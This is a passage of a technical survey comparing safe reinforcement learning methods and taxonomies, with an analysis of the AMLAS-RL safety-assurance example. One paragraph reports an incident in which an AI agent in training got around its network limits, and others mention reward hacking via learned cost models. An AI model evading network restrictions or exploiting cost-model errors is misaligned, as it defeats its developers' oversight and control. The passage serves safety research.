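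*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can do when some safety cost is allowed. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from recorded data or a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then hands over to the cautious policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far and compares the total with the budget. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 0.5, but if the estimate is 0.7, the cautious policy acts instead.

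The agent can still learn to do better than the cautious policy, because it trains in a learned model of the environment. A training run in this model ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, which encourages the agent to find safe actions with a higher return. Wendl and colleagues proved that every episode of learning satisfies the constraint with high probability, and tested the algorithm in simulation and on real hardware. The proof requires smooth dynamics, reliable error bars and a cautious policy that is safe.

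They also argue that keeping reward and cost separate prevents reward hacking, because an agent can't trade harm for a higher score. This holds for harms that the cost records, but not for harms it omits, such as a broken vase. If the cost is a learned model, the agent can also exploit errors in that model.

Safety during training looked less urgent with chatbots, because a harmful answer in training usually reaches only a rater or a scoring program. But an agent that can run code or use a network may cause harm before its first update. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a training run in September 2026 after an agent got around its network limits. The incident suggests that safety during training also matters for language models. A rule about which computers an agent may contact is explicit,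 so developers can enforce it with a filter instead of a learned cost function, provided that the filter covers every route out.

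## The same eight methods placed in each classification

The table places eight methods in six classifications. Most of the later surveys have no heading for two of them, Heger's $\hat{Q}$-learning and learning from human preferences. A dagger (†) marks a placement inferred from a survey's definitions rather than stated in it. "None" means that no heading fits. "RL family" is short for Brunke and colleagues' family of methods that encourage safety in reinforcement learning.

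| Method | García and Fernández | Amodei and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Brunke and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Krasowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{Q}$-learning | Criterion: worst case | Safe exploration: risk-sensitive criteria | None | RL family, Level I† | None | None |
| Ergodicity constraint | Criterion: constrained | Safe exploration: bounded exploration | None | RL family, Level I | None | None |
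| PI-SRL | Exploration: teacher advice | Safe exploration: trusted policy oversight† | Instantaneous: human in the loop† | RL family, Level I† | During training, safety layer† | None |
| Lagrangian method | Criterion: constrained | Safe exploration, no listed approach† | Cumulative and instantaneous | RL family, Level I | After convergence, end-to-end | None |
| Conservative safety critics (CSC) | Criterion and exploration† | Safe exploration, no listed approach† | Cumulative† | RL family, Level I | After convergence, safety layer | None |
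| RL-CBF | Exploration: teacher advice† | Safe exploration: bounded exploration† | None | Certification, Level II | After convergence, safety layer | Projection |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Criterion: constrained† | Safe exploration: trusted policy oversight† | None | Uncertain dynamics, Level II | During training, end-to-end | None |
| Human preferences | Exploration: teacher advice† | Scalable oversight† | None | None | None | None |

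Only 17 of the 48 cells come directly from the works. Another 15 are inferences, and no heading fits in the remaining 16. Many of these gaps have simple causes. Four of the methods are newer than the 2015 survey or took their present form after it. Liu and colleagues cover only model-free learning, which rules out RL-CBF and Berkenkamp's method even though both have a clear limit at every step. Krasowski and colleagues require a hard guarantee and a change to individual actions, so only one of the eight methods fits their classification.

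Some of the inferences are debatable. Zhao and colleagues exclude methods that start with a safety monitor and gradually remove it. PI-SRL is close to such a method, because its baseline controller acts less often as the agent's memory fills. The table still lists the baseline as a safety layer because it remains available in unfamiliar states.

### Joined in one survey, separated in another

Zhao and colleagues put CSC and RL-CBF in the same cell because both have a component that checks the policy's actions. Brunke and colleagues put them in different families and at different levels. CSC learns its critic without a model, whereas RL-CBF starts from partly known equations of motion. An engineer who wants to add a check to an existing policy can begin with Zhao and colleagues' grouping, but one who has no equations of motion needs Brunke and colleagues' distinction.

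The 2015 taxonomy does the opposite with PI-SRL and human preferences, placing both under teacher advice. García and Fernández divide that branch by who starts the exchange rather than by what the teacher provides, which can be an action, a sequence of actions, a set of actions to choose from, or a reward. The 2015 survey's closest method to learning from preferences is a system by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which a person gives the agent a reward between −1 and 1 at each step and can also send advice during a 1.5-second pause.

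When something is about to go wrong, PI-SRL's baseline replaces the learner's action immediately, whereas a reward affects only what the agent learns to do later. A person who sees a robot heading for a vase can save the vase by taking over the controls, but a low score can only teach the robot to avoid vases in the future.

### What became of reversibility

García and Fernández's 2015 survey names being able to return as a type of constraint and connects it to two properties of environments that Ryabko and Hutter had described. An environment is recoverable if the best policy remains achievable after any finite sequence of wrong actions. It is value-stable if, after $k$ wrong actions, the agent can regain the best level of reward in a number of steps that grows more slowly than $k$. If recovery takes $\sqrt{k}$ steps, the agent needs 10 steps to recover from 100 wrong actions and 100 steps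 to recover from 10,000. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint is for environments without these properties, where the agent has to avoid mistakes that it can't undo.

Amodei and colleagues kept the idea a year later as one form of bounded exploration. Leike and colleagues treated irreversible damage as a side effect, and therefore as a specification problem. Ray and colleagues rejected reversibility as a general requirement because it would also forbid useful irreversible actions. Liu and colleagues' constraint tree has no heading for it.

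A deeper reason for its absence is that a cost records what the agent has done, while reversibility concerns what the agent could still do, possibly under another policy. A robot may satisfy the ergodicity constraint without ever going back. To express the constraint as an ordinary cost, designers must first find the set of states that allow a return, which is most of the work. They can then assign a cost of 1 to leaving that set and make the limit zero.

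Brunke and colleagues discuss ergodicity first among their safe exploration methods and contrast it with methods that satisfy constraints. They place it in the Level I family, although Moldovan and Abbeel require a return to be possible with a stated probability. A related method by Mannucci and colleagues appears among the certification methods at Level III. It allows an action only if every predicted next state satisfies the constraints and has a safe backup action. The backup controller must be able to bring the system near a safe state it has visited before. The method is at Level III because it uses a known bound on the system's dynamics.

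The destination often changes too. Suppose a ramp too steep to climb back up leads down to a storeroom where a robot can stand safely forever. If the robot started upstairs, the ergodicity constraint forbids the ramp. A filter that requires only a safe place to stop can allow it, which leaves the robot unharmed but unable to carry any more glasses to the kitchen.

The later surveys mostly retain reversibility in this form. Berkenkamp's method requires a way back to a goal state, and SafeExpOpt-MDP requires a way back to safety. Krasowski and colleagues' replacement category includes backup controllers but does not list the ability to return separately. Wachi and colleagues mention returnability only among their "other" formulations. Researchers now have conditions they can check one action at a time, but they have largely stopped protecting the agent's ability to do other things afterwards.

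### Methods without a constraint

$\hat{Q}$-learning drops out of three surveys because it has no cost and no limit. The exclusion is partly a matter of notation, since the worst-case criterion is equivalent to a limit that rises as far as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w} R\;=\;\max\{\alpha : \text{some policy returns at least } \alpha \text{ in every run}\}.$$

In Heger's example, both policies guarantee a minimum return of $44+2\gamma$. Only the safer policy, $\mu$, can guarantee a higher minimum, up to $310+2\gamma$. Maximizing the worst-case return closely resembles setting a limit on total cost that must hold in every run, with low reward treated as the cost. The main difference is that designers don't choose the limit, so they can't accept a smaller worst-case return as safe enough.

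Learning from human preferences can't be classified this way in the surveys, because it supplies the reward itself and comparisons between answers don't show where acceptable behavior begins. Brunke and colleagues' problem statement could treat people's preferences as an unknown part of the task cost, but none of their families covers learning it from comparisons.

Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, adds a cost model and a limit on average cost. These additions are enough to place it under Liu's cumulative constraints, Brunke's Level I and Zhao's end-to-end methods, at least by the form of its objective. Both the preferences and the new constraint come from human raters. The surveys can classify a constraint learned from people as long as it reaches the algorithm in the same form as any other constraint.

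### Rivals or independent axes?

Most of these classifications answer different questions, so a method can appear in several without contradiction. Two axes are independent if a method's place on one doesn't determine its place on the other. CSC and RL-CBF are a good test of independence because Zhao and colleagues group them together.

| Question | CSC | RL-CBF |
|---|---|---|
| What part of learning changes? | The objective and the choice of actions | The choice of actions |
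| What kind of accident does it address? | Harm during exploration | Harm during exploration |
| What form does the limit take? | Expected total cost, which equals the probability of failure | A limit at every step |
| What are the data for? | Learning a policy and a safety critic | Learning a policy and correcting a known model |
| How strong is the guarantee, by Brunke's levels? | Level I | Level II |
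| When does it apply? | Surveys disagree | Surveys disagree |
| Where does the method enforce safety? | In a safety layer and in the policy update | In a safety layer |
| What happens to a rejected action? | The policy draws another | The filter moves it to the nearest safe action |

The last row shows that a survey's axis can be useful even for a method the survey excludes. CSC draws actions from its policy until one passes its learned critic, up to a limit of 100 draws. Without that limit, each acceptable action would have the same probability as under Krasowski's masking formula. CSC is therefore nearly a masking method, although its critic can't provide the hard guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues require. If acceptable actions have a total probability of 5 percent, all 100 draws fail about 0.6 percent of the time.

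The surveys disagree on timing. In an appendix, Brunke and colleagues credit both methods with satisfying their constraints during and after learning, while Zhao and colleagues place both under safety after convergence. The placement of RL-CBF is hard to explain, because Zhao and colleagues describe barrier functions as the typical way to keep policies inside a safe set during training. Neither disagreement is a reason to reject timing as an axis of classification.

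The classifications differ less on Berkenkamp's method. Brunke and colleagues credit it with stability during and after learning but leave its entries for constraint satisfaction blank. Zhao and colleagues count the same guarantee as state-wise safety, because staying inside the region of attraction is a condition on every step. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who compared only the tables could think that the two surveys reported different results.

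The 2015 split between changing the criterion and changing exploration mostly matches where the eight methods enforce safety. Methods that change the criterion build safety into the policy, while PI-SRL and RL-CBF change exploration by overriding actions. CSC does both. Human preferences are the exception, since the 2015 taxonomy puts human rewards under exploration even though they train the policy. The taxonomy also puts demonstrations and initial knowledge under exploration, and neither needs a component that overrides actions.

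Krasowski's categories subdivide the methods that correct actions, so they don't apply to methods without a filter. Brunke's levels depend partly on the form of the limit. A limit on expected total cost belongs to Level I however strong the proof that a method meets it, while a limit at every step can belong to any of the three levels. Sorting by kind of accident hardly separates methods within safe reinforcement learning, since seven of the eight address safe exploration. It is still useful at the edge of the field, because it has a category for work on human preferences and the constraint surveys don't.

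Methods that share the same form of limit can differ in when they satisfy it. CSC and the usual Lagrangian method both limit an expected total, but Brunke and colleagues credit a Lagrangian method with satisfying its constraint only after learning. Prior knowledge also needs its own axis, because two filters can enforce the same limit while one needs equations of motion and the other needs examples of failure. Because the eight methods were picked by hand, they can't establish that any two axes always go together, although they can show that some are separable.

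### Which classification to use

The form of the limit is the best place to start when choosing an algorithm, because methods that solve different problems aren't interchangeable. Either Liu's constraint tree or Wachi's longer list works for this step. Zhao's division then shows whether a method is meant to be safe while it learns, and Brunke's families show what the designers have to know beforehand. Krasowski's categories are useful once the designers have decided on a filter.

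The office manager who wants no broken glasses from the first day and has no model of the office cannot use RL-CBF or Berkenkamp's method, because both need a model. CSC is also unsuitable, because it has to experience failures before its critic is accurate. Of the eight methods, PI-SRL comes closest to meeting the manager's needs, provided that someone can supply a safe baseline controller and that learning stops after the imitation step.

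Finding a research gap usually requires crossing two classifications. García and Fernández did this in 2015 and found no method that both optimized long-term risk and detected immediate risk. CSC partly fills that gap by combining a constrained objective with a check on each action. But both parts rely on the same critic, which is unreliable early in training, when an independent teacher would be most useful. Some combinations have no methods because the definitions rule them out, as with a limit on expected total cost and Level III.

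A safety argument has to connect a requirement, a method and evidence that the method meets the requirement. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a process for building such arguments. It adapts AMLAS, a process for machine learning in autonomous systems that was designed around supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. The six stages of AMLAS-RL cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Developers return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

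The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The developers tested the trained vehicle in 1,000 random trials. A separate verification team later ran its own tests, including 250 trials that started close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Term in the reward | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
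| Reach the destination with energy left in at least 60 percent of missions | Positive for moving closer | 60.2 percent | 57.6 percent |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | −0.1 per step | 15.94 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Collide in at most 10 percent of missions | −10 per collision | 7.56 percent | 7.6 percent |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in the random trials but fails the first two near the obstacle. They recommend revisiting the training and testing plans.

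The classifications by constraint form show a problem even in the random trials. The second requirement sets a limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones for every mission, but the test reports an average. If half the missions spent 2 steps in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 16, yet half the missions would break the rule. The reward doesn't include the limit either; it only penalizes a collision as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. Imrie and colleagues mention the option of using a CMDP, which would let the developers set the limits directly, but its usual form would still limit only the average.

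The 60.2 percent result for reaching the destination is also weak evidence that the true rate is at least 60 percent, because the margin of error with 1,000 trials is about 3 percentage points. The 57.6 percent result near the obstacle is similarly weak evidence of failure, since the margin with 250 trials is about 6 points.

Imrie and colleagues also used model checking, which computes probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behavior. The formulas printed in their paper swap collision and arrival, so under the paper's definitions they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions and arrival in at most 10 percent. The reported results, 60.4 percent arrivals and 5.8 percent collisions, suggest that the error is only in the text. But a verifier given those formulas would have approved a vehicle that usually crashes, and none of Brunke's safety levels would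 have revealed the mistake.

Other stages of the argument need other classifications. The vehicle learned by crashing in a simulator, so under Zhao's division its developers sought safety only after training. Imrie and colleagues suggest that developers could add a shield if the vehicle fails during deployment. The shield would substitute a predefined safe action, which Krasowski and colleagues would call replacement. Imrie and colleagues also warn that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. Such a vehicle could still meet all three requirements, and only Amodei's classification, of the six, has a heading for this problem.
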